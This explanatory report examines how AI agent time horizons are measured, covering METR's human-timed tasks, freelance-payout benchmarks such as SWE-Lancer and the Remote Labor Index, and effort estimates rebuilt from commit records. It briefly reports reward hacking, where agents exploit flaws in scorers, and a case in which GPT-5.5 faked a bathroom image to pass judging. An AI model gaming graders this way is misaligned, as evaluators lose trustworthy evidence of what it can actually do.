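# Cheaper substitutes for purpose-built, human-timed long tasks in testing AI agents

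## What does a human-timed long task cost, and what does the timing buy?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it run commands, edit files and keep working until it submits a result. Developers, governments and independent evaluators test agents to learn how large a piece of work they can finish without help. A common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit research organisation, published the method in March 2025. An agent with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The two hours describe the difficulty of the task, and the agent usually finishes much sooner than the person would.

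The measure depends on timing people on the same tasks. Evaluators can pay for that when the tasks take minutes or a few hours, but most tasks of that length are now too easy for agents, and tasks that take weeks or months are very expensive to build and time. Evaluators have turned to cheaper substitutes: freelance jobs with known payouts, durations taken from software teams' records of changes and requests, expert estimates of how long tasks take, durations inferred from model results, and long tasks assembled from short ones. Each substitute loses some of what purpose-built, human-timed tasks provide, though those tasks have faults too.

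### From a task to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) combined three collections of tasks. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven research-engineering problems of eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66 tasks, which were single steps of 1 to 30 seconds, to measure older and weaker models as well.

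An HCAST task consists of written instructions, some starting files and a program that scores the result between 0 and 1. One of the longer tasks is to write code that matches payments across time zones and currencies and catches duplicates. Its specification is 3,000 words long, and METR's data list the task at 23 hours 37 minutes of human time, as Marcus notes in *The latest AI scaling graph*. When a score is continuous, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance and counts anything below it as failure.

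METR then pays skilled professionals, called baseliners, to attempt the task. They have about five years of experience on average, and each timed attempt is called a baseline. Baseliners work in the same computing environment as the agent and usually know nothing about the project beforehand. METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and pays bonuses for success and for speed. The task length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For two successes of four and nine hours, this is √(4 × 9) = 6 hours, while the ordinary average is 6.5. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because human times spread out roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with a long tail of slow attempts.

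The agent attempts each task several times, about eight in the original paper. METR then fits a curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the task length, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The baselines supply t, and the fit finds the h and β that best match the agent's record. When t = h, the two logarithms cancel whatever β is, so p = σ(0) = 1/2, which is why h is the 50% horizon.

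With natural logarithms, the formula reduces to p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). An agent with h = 2 hours and β = 1 has a predicted success rate of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, on an eight-hour task and 80% on a half-hour task. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.8 to 1.

The formula depends only on t/h, the ratio of task length to time horizon. If every task length is half what it should be, the estimated time horizon is also half what it should be, and the curve fits just as well. More agent runs can't reveal this error, so finding it requires better information about the human times.

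The formula also assumes that difficulty for an agent rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed that assumption using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and close to the assumed straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The close fit above 30 minutes is mildly reassuring for long tasks, but only for the lengths the data cover, and Fithian recommends rechecking the fit as benchmarks add longer tasks.

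### How much timing stands behind the published figures

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines, totalling 2,529 hours. Of the baselines, 249 were attempts at tasks that take seconds, so nearly all the hours went into the other 558, which averaged about four and a half hours each. The paper reports 286 successes, in one place out of about 460 attempts at HCAST tasks (62%) and in another out of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks together (51%). METR had no usable baseline for 21 of the 169 tasks, so its researchers estimated how long those tasks would take people.

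In January 2026 METR released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or the scoring had errors. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the other 26. In the earlier suite, it had timed people on 6 of the 14. The best-known human-timed suite was therefore already using estimates as a substitute for human timing on most of its longest tasks.

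The extra tasks narrowed the error bars. For Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, the upper bound fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But those error bars come from resampling tasks and agent runs, with each task length taken as exact, so they leave out the uncertainty from missing baselines.

Even this suite soon ran short of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described it as nearly saturated, meaning that the strongest models succeeded at most of it. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, reached a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by the news site The Decoder. METR added a warning to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI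 Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Statistical choices also matter more near the ceiling. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

METR changed its tests again on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR added much longer tasks, judging by estimates of their human times, and some with a less clearly defined goal, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful.

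### An illustration: timing one month-long task

Kwa and colleagues count a working month as 167 hours. To compare the cost of running agents with human pay, they use a wage of $143.61 an hour, the average salary of a Google L4 engineer divided by 2,000 hours. The Decoder reports in *METR introduces a new metric* that later METR work assumes $150, so the earlier figure is still reasonable to use.

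At that wage, one attempt at a month-long task costs 167 hours × $143.61, or about $24,000. Suppose half of attempts succeed and the evaluator wants three successes, so that one unusually fast or slow person does not determine the task length. Timing a single task then takes six attempts and costs about $144,000, not including the cost of building the task. The six attempts take about 1,000 hours, roughly 40% of all the human time in METR's original paper. Timing twenty such tasks would cost about $2.9 million.

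These figures are illustrative, and the true cost could be much lower or higher. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR authors said that baselines cost over $150,000. Spread over 2,529 hours, that is about $59 an hour, if the sum and the hours cover the same attempts. At that rate, timing the month-long task would cost about $59,000, or less if some people gave up early. But a 50% success rate is probably too high, because METR's baseliners often fell below it on the longer tasks they were given. If one attempt in four succeeded, three successes would take twelve attempts and cost $288,000 at the Google wage.

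Building the task costs extra. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the paper's main authors called task construction and baselining "both super expensive" and wrote that the team did the least work that would give a sufficiently robust result. Realistic long tasks also tend to have success criteria too complex for a program to check, so the evaluator may have to pay experts to grade every agent run.

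### How good is the clock?

For this money, an evaluator gets a task length that doesn't depend on any model's performance. A successful baseline also proves that a person can finish the task from the instructions alone. The recordings show how people spend their time on a task. METR's staff watched 50 of them and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

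The resulting numbers are still biased, and the bias probably grows with length. METR averages only the successful attempts, and the people who would have needed longest are the most likely to stop before succeeding. The HCAST contributor who wrote the *Notes* points out that an effective cut-off at eight hours can hide almost any difference above it. Suppose one task takes people 1 to 10 hours and another takes them 1 to 100 hours, with every duration in each range equally likely. If only times under eight hours count, both tasks get a length (the geometric mean) of about 4 hours. Without the cut-off, the lengths would be about 4.8 and 39 hours. The failure rate would reveal the difference, since 93% of attempts at the second task would run out of time, but it isn't used to calculate task length.

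The pay scheme made this worse because, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, it encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Kwa and colleagues still had reasons for leaving failures out. Many people failed because they lacked the right expertise, got bored or were interrupted, and such failures are weak evidence of how hard the task is for a model.

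METR also applied its formula to the baseliners. It paid them for up to eight hours per task, so the natural result would have been a time horizon of about eight hours, but the result was about 1.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues consider this artificially low because of the incentives, and they are probably right. Still, "a time horizon of eight hours" does not mean "as good as one of METR's contractors given eight hours", since the contractors themselves fell far short of eight hours on the same measure.

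ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated how much these choices matter. Including the failed human attempts raised models' time horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, which is how long the best models' time horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, the doubling time could be wrong too if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias the analysis did not test.

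What evaluators should pay for depends on whether they want to measure the level or the trend. Approximate task lengths are enough to show that agents are improving quickly, because the longest of the original tasks is about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. The *Notes* contributor dropped all the tasks with estimated lengths and got almost the same forecast. But agents at the time failed most of those tasks, so errors in METR's estimates had little effect on the curves. Current agents complete many long tasks, so such errors now matter. The METR note acknowledges that, because most of the longer tasks are untimed, a consistent error in their lengths could distort how much progress seemed to accelerate in 2025.

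Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes the more basic objection that METR's baseliners are a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR accepts that top engineers would be faster than its contractors. It also says that its task lengths probably overstate how long an expert would need in an ordinary job, because professionals normally know the project they are working on. Discarding failures biases the lengths in the opposite direction, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

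### Five properties of a valid measurement

A sound test of long work needs accurate task lengths, accurate grading, resemblance to real work, continuity and freedom from contamination. Human timing directly provides only the first, and a cheaper method may do better than METR's suite on some of the others.

A task's length is accurate if the hours assigned to it match the working time of a clearly described kind of person. The description matters as much as the number because the developers who maintain a code repository know it well and can be many times faster than outsiders. An untimed estimate may be good enough for some purposes, but nobody can tell how far off it is without a few timed human runs for comparison.

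Grading is accurate when the scorer passes finished work and fails everything else. Grading mistakes distort the time horizon, as timing mistakes do. If a scorer wrongly rejects one correct solution in five, an agent that solves 62.5% of tasks of a given length appears to solve 50%, and with β = 1 its time horizon is about 40% too short. Reward hacking causes errors in the other direction, because the agent gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scorer without doing the work. METR searches its runs for reward hacking with software and by hand, and several people review the suspicious runs.

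METR's suite is weakest in its resemblance to real work, partly because it needs human baselines. Kwa and colleagues list five ways in which their tasks differ from ordinary jobs: a program does the scoring, no other agents take part, resources are seldom scarce, single mistakes rarely ruin the result, and the environment changes only when the agent acts. They kept the tasks forgiving partly to limit the cost of human attempts. They also rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as unclear scoring or a changing environment. The average was 3.2 and no task exceeded 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. On HCAST tasks, each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than task length alone would predict. Success rates rose at similar speeds on messier and cleaner tasks, so messiness is a weaker reason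 to doubt the measured trend than the measured levels.

Continuity is how much a task requires planning, remembering decisions and living with earlier mistakes, as long work does. Total hours don't measure it. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up and work in parallel. Its model of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair uncovers new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. Most projects that take people months also involve colleagues and feedback, but Time Horizon 1.1 has no task in which the agent goes back and forth with a person.

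Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a task or its solution, so the model can recall an answer that a person would have to work out. METR keeps most of its tasks private, but some HCAST tasks have public solutions. The *Notes* contributor repeated the analysis on private tasks only. After a correction that restored the seconds-long tasks, the forecast date for month-long tasks was half a year later using all models, and two years later using only those since GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The METR author who replied warned against reading much into such a result, since only 32 of the 170 tasks were HCAST tasks with full privacy. He wrote that he would have liked 170 high-quality private tasks, but there had not been time to build them.

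## What does the price of a freelance job say about its length?

Freelance marketplaces hold many jobs that clients have already described, paid for and accepted. An evaluator can turn these into realistic tests without having to invent tasks. Longer jobs generally cost more, so dividing a job's price by an hourly wage gives an estimate of its length. This estimate costs almost nothing to produce, but it can easily be several times too long or too short.

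### How SWE-Lancer works

The main benchmark of this kind is SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI released in February 2025. It contains over 1,400 software jobs from the marketplace Upwork, with total payouts of $1 million (Miserendino, Wang et al., *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark*, 2025). Payouts range from $50 for a bug fix to $32,000 for a new feature. The jobs all come from Expensify, which makes an app for managing expenses, publishes the app's code and pays freelancers to improve it. Expensify counts 1,488 jobs and puts the smallest payout at $250, which conflicts with OpenAI's figure of $50.

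In a coding task, the agent has to fix a bug or add a feature in Expensify's code. End-to-end tests then operate the app as a user would and check the result. Experienced engineers verified each test three times. In a management task, the agent reads several freelancers' proposals for a job and picks one. Its answer counts as correct if it matches the proposal Expensify's manager chose before hiring.

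Inspect Evals' *SWE-Lancer*, a version of the benchmark in a UK government code library, covers the public part of the data. It has 198 coding tasks, three of which it leaves out as faulty, and 265 management tasks. It reports the share of tasks an agent completed and their total price, counted as the agent's earnings. The data for each task include a title, a description and a price, but no working time.

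When SWE-Lancer came out, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 8.0% of the public coding tasks and 37.0% of the public management tasks. The best model overall, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed tasks worth $403,000 of the $1 million total. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, completed 81.4% of the public coding tasks and its predecessor 76.0%, according to the website Digital Applied, which summarises the appendix to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026). The comparison with GPT-4o isn't exact, because OpenAI revised the tasks in July 2025 to remove the need for an internet connection, which had made results vary. Some of the gain could also come from contamination, since Expensify's code is public. Even so, such a large gain would be valuable evidence about time horizons if the benchmark recorded how long the jobs took.

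### From dollars to hours

Suppose an agent completes half of the jobs that pay $1,000. If freelancers earn $50 an hour, such a job takes them 20 hours, so the agent has a 20-hour time horizon. If they earn $150 an hour, the same performance gives the agent a time horizon of 6 hours 40 minutes. The $32,000 feature would take 640 hours (nearly four working months) at $50 an hour, and 213 hours (about five weeks) at $150 an hour.

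If the assumed wage is wrong, every estimated task length is off by the same factor, and so is the time horizon. The estimated growth over time would still be correct, because the factor cancels when an evaluator divides one model's time horizon by another's.

That is a problem because hourly wages differ between jobs. A specialist who charges $150 an hour and finishes in four hours earns $600, and so does a generalist who charges $30 and takes 20 hours. Expensify invites freelancers from all over the world, and a payout that equals a day's ordinary pay in one country may equal a week's in another. A client who needs a repair by tomorrow may also pay double for the same few hours of work.

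Clients may also raise the price of a job that nobody takes. If the offer goes from $250 to $1,000, the length estimated from a fixed hourly wage quadruples. Sometimes the new price is more accurate because freelancers had noticed that the job was harder than it looked, and sometimes they were just busy. Expensify's account gives no rule for how the company sets or raises its prices, so the payouts alone don't show which explanation applies.

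Freelancers also have to make up for the time they spend on losing proposals. Suppose a freelancer spends two hours on each proposal and wins one job in five, so that each job won comes with eight hours of losing proposals. At $50 an hour, a $1,000 payout covers 20 hours of work, but only 12 of them are spent on the job itself. Dividing the payout by the hourly rate therefore overstates the job's length by two-thirds.

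Pay on Upwork has also shifted since language models arrived. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by two UCLA researchers, Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang, of 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. The study found that demand for the work most exposed to language models fell by about 7% and moved towards cheaper freelancers. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication Huxiu, reports that Upwork's average income per contract in generative AI and creative work fell 13% in a year. Dividing pay by a fixed hourly wage would make those jobs look 13% shorter. The jobs may have shrunk, or freelancers may have charged less for the same work.

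A job's price is some indication of how much work it involves. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and also involved more hours. But that study could separate budgets from hours because it had data on hours.

### Large payouts for short decisions

Price and working time differ most in SWE-Lancer's management tasks. Each task is priced at the payment in the job posting, although the agent only has to choose a proposal. Expensify doesn't say how long its managers take to choose, but suppose one needs half an hour for a job that pays $8,000. At $50 an hour, the conversion gives a task length of 160 hours, or four weeks of full-time work, which is 320 times too long.

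An agent can also "earn" money on management tasks by guessing, whereas it could hardly write a working feature by chance. If every management task has four proposals, an agent that picks at random is right a quarter of the time, so it would earn about $125,000 on average from tasks worth $500,000. Matching the manager's choice is also an imperfect sign of good judgement, since a rejected proposal might have worked just as well.

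Claude 3.5 Sonnet's $403,000 total combines coding and management tasks, so only part of it came from writing code. Expensify notes that models did better at management than at coding, so time-horizon estimates based on SWE-Lancer should leave out the management tasks.

### When freelancers report their hours

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), released in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, includes both prices and working times for its projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) bought samples of past work from Upwork freelancers, added some projects from elsewhere and kept 240 after review. Most of the work is in design and multimedia, such as animation, 3D models, architecture, music and web games. Each project consists of written instructions, input files and the professional's finished work. The team keeps 230 of the projects private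 to limit contamination.

Freelancers received an average of $41 for each sample, so the initial 550 samples cost about $22,500, slightly less than a single attempt at a month-long task at the Google wage. Reviewing and cleaning them cost extra. RLI is harder than freelance work in general because Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories, where models could already do many of the projects. They also left out work that requires a team or contact with the client.

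The people who did the work reported how long it took and what they earned. The projects took 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 and a maximum of 450. The average price was $632.60, the median $200 and the maximum $22,500. Dividing the average price by the average time gives about $22 an hour, although the two averages cover slightly different sets of projects, since 95% have a price and 84% have a time. Converting the average price to hours at the Google engineer's rate of $143.61 an hour would give 4.4 hours, less than a sixth of the reported average.

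Even the $22 hourly wage gives unreliable estimates for the largest projects, which matter most for measuring long work. Dividing price by that wage puts the most expensive project at over 1,000 hours, more than twice the longest time anyone reported. Expensive projects probably pay more per hour, so a fixed wage would overstate their length.

A better conversion would let the wage vary with the price. Mazeika and colleagues plotted price against working time on logarithmic scales and found a correlation of 0.785. The square of this is 0.62, so price accounts for about 62% of the variation in the logarithm of working time. The remaining error follows from the shape of the data. Working times are roughly log-normal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. In such a distribution, the mean divided by the median equals e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms.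 With a mean of 28.9 and a median of 11.5, σ is about 1.36. After the best straight-line prediction from price, the standard deviation that remains is

1.36 × √(1 − 0.785²) ≈ 0.84

Since e^0.84 is about 2.3, roughly a third of the predicted times would be wrong by more than a factor of 2.3, and one in twenty by more than a factor of 5. A factor of 2.3 is also the typical spread between people on METR's tasks, so a time predicted from price with a well-fitted conversion might be about as informative as one timed attempt. But fitting the conversion requires recorded hours for a good number of jobs, and SWE-Lancer doesn't include hours for any.

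The true error may also be larger. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, see the correlation as a sign that the reported hours are somewhat realistic. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person reported both numbers. Some of the prices were professionals' estimates of a fair price for redoing the work from scratch rather than actual payments, and many professionals presumably calculated those estimates from the hours.

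Brand and Burnham also looked at the ten public projects, where price is sometimes a poor guide to time. The most expensive, a set of designs for an apartment, took 22 hours, while a cheaper set of 3D animations of earbuds took 60. Comparing professions is even harder. They point out that two hours with an experienced corporate lawyer could cost more than the average RLI project.

A job that takes many hours is also not necessarily one continuous task. Brand and Burnham attribute RLI's long working times to the many fiddly details in multimedia work. The apartment project requires three bathroom designs and six furniture layouts, most of which several people could draw at the same time.

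### What a dollar total measures

A payout measures what a buyer paid, which is useful for economic questions. Mazeika and colleagues use prices, without working times, to calculate "autoflation", the fall in the cost of a fixed set of projects once clients can use agents. For each project they take the lower of the human price and the cost of a successful agent, then add up the results. Suppose two projects cost $200 and $800, and an agent completes only the first, for $5. The pair now costs $805 instead of $1,000, so autoflation is 19.5%.

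A dollar total is a fragile measure of ability because it can depend on a few expensive jobs. The most expensive RLI project accounts for $22,500 of the $143,991 total, or nearly 16%. Half of the priced projects cost $200 or less, and together they are worth at most about as much as that one project. An agent that completed only that project would "earn" 13 times as much as Manus, the best agent at launch, which made $1,720 from about six projects.

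Ranking models by dollars earned can also give a different order from ranking them by jobs completed. At launch, GPT-5 earned $1,180 by completing 1.7% of the projects, while xAI's Grok 4 completed 2.1% and earned $858. In SWE-Lancer, one $32,000 feature is worth as much as 640 bug fixes at $50 each. The share of jobs completed is therefore a better guide to ability, though it counts a $50 bug fix and a $32,000 feature equally.

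### Hours without a time horizon

RLI scores have risen quickly. At launch, the leading agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of projects to the professional's standard. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, by Anthropic's Fable 5, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gave the same ranking. Part of the gain probably comes from giving agents more time and support. Many of the first agents had one hour per project, while the latest had up to 24 hours, more professional software and a second agent that criticised their work for them to revise.

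RLI saves money on timing, but grading uses up some of the savings. For each project, three people compare the agent's work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. At launch, they agreed 94.4% of the time and averaged 11.4 minutes per judgement. With three judgements for each of 240 projects, grading takes about 137 hours per agent, and Mazeika and colleagues expect judgements to take longer as agents improve.

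The Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, which ranked the AI models well but was far too generous, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects while people accepted 6.25%. For the apartment project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the bathroom, although its 3D model was crude. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software, which current agents can't do reliably.

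METR's curve doesn't suit RLI projects, even though most of them have a working time. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates stay flat or rise slightly as human working time increases, and METR's formula gives no sensible answer for such data. For example, if an agent completes 15.8% of projects at the median length of 11.5 hours, its time horizon is about 2.2 hours with β = 1. With a nearly flat curve (β = 0.1), the same success rate gives a time horizon of about two thousandths of a second. If success rises with length, β is negative, and the formula predicts that the agent does better on tasks longer than its time horizon than on shorter ones.

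Mistakes in the reported hours could hide some of the expected decline, but probably not all of it. If the times were typically wrong by a factor of two at random, the slope would shrink by only about a quarter. The small number of successes is a better reason for caution, because only 38 of the 240 projects (15.8%) succeeded, and those are spread over all lengths.

The Center for AI Safety attributes the flat curve to the variety of work in RLI and to the many things besides length that decide whether an agent succeeds. Transcribing music is quick for a skilled professional but still beyond the models, while they finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. This explanation seems the most likely one. It also means that accurate human hours wouldn't be enough to produce a time horizon from such varied work.

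The Center for AI Safety accepts that longer tasks are harder for models within specific fields such as coding. SWE-Lancer's jobs are all coding jobs, so they are a better test of whether prices can replace timing. OpenAI or Expensify could ask the original freelancers how long a sample of the jobs took. Upwork's records might also help, since Mazeika and colleagues collected both hours and earnings for 275 other jobs on the site when they checked how typical their projects were.

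## How long did recorded work take, and for whom?

Employees and volunteers write most software without a price for each job, but their tools record when each step happened. Evaluators can use those dates to estimate how long a finished task took, then give the same task to an agent. The estimate costs almost nothing, compared with about $24,000 for one timed attempt at a month-long task. Many recorded projects ran for months, so they have the continuity that short tasks lack. But most records show when something happened, not how long anyone worked on it, and they mostly cover people who already knew the project well.

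### What the records contain

Developers save sets of changes in a version-control system as commits, each with an author and a timestamp. Robles, Capiluppi and colleagues (2022), in *Development Effort Estimation in Free/Open Source Software from Activity in Version Control*, point out that the timestamp records when the developer saved the changes but not how long the work took. Commits also leave out reading, design discussions, meetings and discarded attempts. Many projects later "squash" their commits, combining all those for a finished change into one, so thirty timestamps spread over two weeks can become a single timestamp. Bots also make some commits, including nearly a quarter of those in OpenStack, a cloud-computing project.

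When a change is ready, the developer usually opens a pull request, which asks the project to add the change to its main code. The hosting site records when the request opened and when a maintainer merged (accepted) it. Developers normally do most of the work before they open the request, so the time between the two dates mainly covers review, corrections and waiting.

Many teams also describe each bug or feature in a ticket and update its status, for example from "in progress" to "done". The time between those two updates includes the reading and design work that commits don't record, but also nights, weekends and time spent on other tickets. If a developer keeps four tickets in progress for the same ten working days, the ticket dates add up to 40 days of work. Dividing each ticket's time by four corrects the total, but it gives a quick fix and a difficult feature the same length. People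 also forget to update tickets, so a job that ends on Tuesday may stay "in progress" until Friday's meeting.

Logged hours come closest to what an evaluator needs, because developers enter the time they worked and can include meetings and failed attempts. But they may fill in the timesheet from memory at the end of the week or charge hours to whichever ticket still has a budget. Outside evaluators can most easily use public projects, but volunteers on those projects have little reason to log their hours, unlike companies that bill clients by the hour.

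Story points are a kind of expert estimate. A team assigns them to its tickets before starting work, to compare their expected sizes. Suppose five developers complete 80 points in two weeks, working 400 hours in total. The average is five hours per point, so an 8-point ticket converts to 40 hours, even if it actually took 100. Another team may use a different scale, so the conversion holds only within one team.

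### Rebuilding work sessions from commits

An evaluator can still estimate active time from commits by grouping them into work sessions. The evaluator takes the original, unsquashed commits, removes those made by bots, and combines accounts that belong to the same person. (OpenStack's history had 1,840 author identities for 1,410 people.) The evaluator then sorts each person's commits by time and starts a new session wherever the gap between two commits is longer than a chosen cutoff. Each session lasts from its first commit to its last, and active time is the total length of all the sessions.

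For example, suppose a developer commits at 9:00, 9:20, 10:05, 14:00 and 14:30. With a three-hour cutoff, the gap between 10:05 and 14:00 splits the commits into two sessions of 65 and 30 minutes, for a total of 95 minutes of active time. With a four-hour cutoff, all five commits belong to one session of five and a half hours. The correct total depends on what the developer did between 10:05 and 14:00, which the timestamps don't record.

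In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) applied this method to their own project. They built two versions of an Atari 2600 emulator, a program that reproduces the behaviour of the games console's hardware. Coding agents wrote large parts of the code, so the project illustrates the method but doesn't show how fast human developers work.

The project has 373 commits over 29 days. Maier and colleagues grouped these into sessions, starting a new one when the gap between commits exceeded three hours. That cutoff is much longer than the median gap within sessions, about 13 minutes, but shorter than a night's break. They found 52 sessions with a total of 137 active hours. The project was idle for the other 80% of the 29 days, mostly because the lead programmer was travelling without reliable internet.

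A two-hour cutoff gives 106 hours and a four-hour cutoff gives 162. Maier and colleagues describe their result as insensitive to the cutoff, which is fair for the order-of-magnitude estimate they wanted. The choice matters more for a task length, since the highest figure is 53% above the lowest. Raising the cutoff from three hours to four adds about 25 hours, and this increase comes from only seven or eight gaps, since each is between three and four hours long.

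The method also omits work done before the first commit of each session. Half an hour of such work in each of the 52 sessions would add 26 hours. An evaluator can add a fixed allowance for each session but can't tell from the commits how large it should be.

Errors are larger for people who commit rarely. Someone who works eight hours a day but commits only at 12:00 and 17:30 never makes two commits within three hours of each other. Every session then has a single commit and a length of zero, so the estimated active time is zero. *Temporal Analysis of Literary and Programming Prose* (2012) grouped the commits of eight software projects into sessions and found average lengths from about two hours to seven and a half. Projects are hard to compare this way because the differences may reflect how long people worked or just how often they committed.

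To measure how long one task took, the evaluator also has to decide which commits belong to it. A developer may switch between two features within a session, and two developers may share one feature. Adding the two developers' sessions gives the total labour, but one person might have needed less time, because they wouldn't have to coordinate with anyone, or more, because they may lack something the other developer knew.

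### Comparing the estimates with other evidence

The most direct way to test reconstructed hours would be to compare them with hours that developers recorded separately. In *The standard coder*, Wright and Ziegler (2019) decided that recording people's coding minute by minute would be too invasive, slow and error-prone. They instead tested their model, which is more flexible than a fixed cutoff, on simulated developers. For each minute, the model estimates the probability that a developer is coding, based on the person's usual working hours and the commits before and after. A three-hour gap between commits can count as less coding time than a 40-minute gap, because the longer gap probably includes breaks while the shorter one is probably uninterrupted work.

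The simulated developers worked from nine to five on weekdays and made one commit per 25 minutes of coding on average. When the model had at least 100 commits to learn from, its estimates had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.75 with actual coding time. They therefore account for about half of the variation (0.48 to 0.56, the squared correlations), even for developers with unusually regular habits. The model counts only activity that can lead to a commit, so even perfect estimates would leave out meetings.

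Wright and Ziegler then trained a second model to predict coding time from the content of a change. For one edit that deleted two lines of Java and added eight, it predicted a little over seven minutes. Its predictions almost perfectly matched the average times for large groups of changes, but the times used for comparison were themselves gaps between commits. Wright and Ziegler neither expected nor needed the model to be accurate for individual changes, but an evaluator who wants to know the length of one task does need that accuracy.

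Robles and colleagues emailed 6,699 contributors to six large open-source projects, including Linux and MediaWiki, to ask whether they worked on the project full time and roughly how many hours a week they spent on it. They received 1,028 answers. They compared these with the number of commits each person had made in six months, and chose the commit threshold for each project that best separated full-time developers from the rest.

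Suppose the threshold is 60 commits in six months. Anyone with at least 60 counts as having worked six person-months, whether they made 60 commits or 300. Someone with 30 commits counts as having worked 6 × 30/60 = 3 person-months. The researchers chose the threshold with a measure they call goodness:

goodness = 1 − |f₊ − f₋| / (t + f₊ + f₋)

Here t is the number of full-time developers the threshold identifies correctly, f₊ is the number of others it wrongly counts as full-time, and f₋ is the number of full-time developers it misses. With t = 40 and ten errors of each kind, goodness is 1, the highest possible score, even though the threshold has misclassified 20 people. This is reasonable for estimating a project's total effort, because the errors cancel, but they don't cancel for a task that one person did.

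Robles and colleagues describe their model as the first of its kind that developers had validated, but it tests commit counts over half a year, not reconstructed sessions. The evidence behind each threshold can also be thin. In OpenStack, the threshold for 1,410 contributors rests on answers from 91 people. The researchers dropped their original one-month period after developers' feedback showed it was a poor choice, so the method is even less suitable for a task of a few days.

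Commit times are better evidence of when people work. *Do Programmers Work at Night or During the Weekend?* (2018) reports a correlation of 0.74 between commit activity and chat activity at one company. The working day appeared to start only 15 minutes later in the commits than in the chat logs. An evaluator could use such patterns to subtract nights and weekends from the time between a ticket's dates, but would still not know how the developer divided the working day between tasks.

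Time estimates based on commits may be more accurate for very long tasks, because random errors across hundreds of sessions partly cancel in the total. Systematic errors, such as missing the work before each session's first commit, stay the same percentage of the total however long the project is. Comparing commit-based estimates with reliable timesheets for a few projects that have both would show how large those errors are.

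### Merge dates mostly measure waiting

Merge dates are easy to collect because hosting sites store them for every accepted pull request. Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, tried to predict the time from opening to merging. Their models used only what a maintainer could see at the start, such as the description's length, the number of lines and files changed, and the project's popularity. The models explained 12% of the variation in time to merge, with an average error of 24 hours, and 20% of the variation in the number of review comments.

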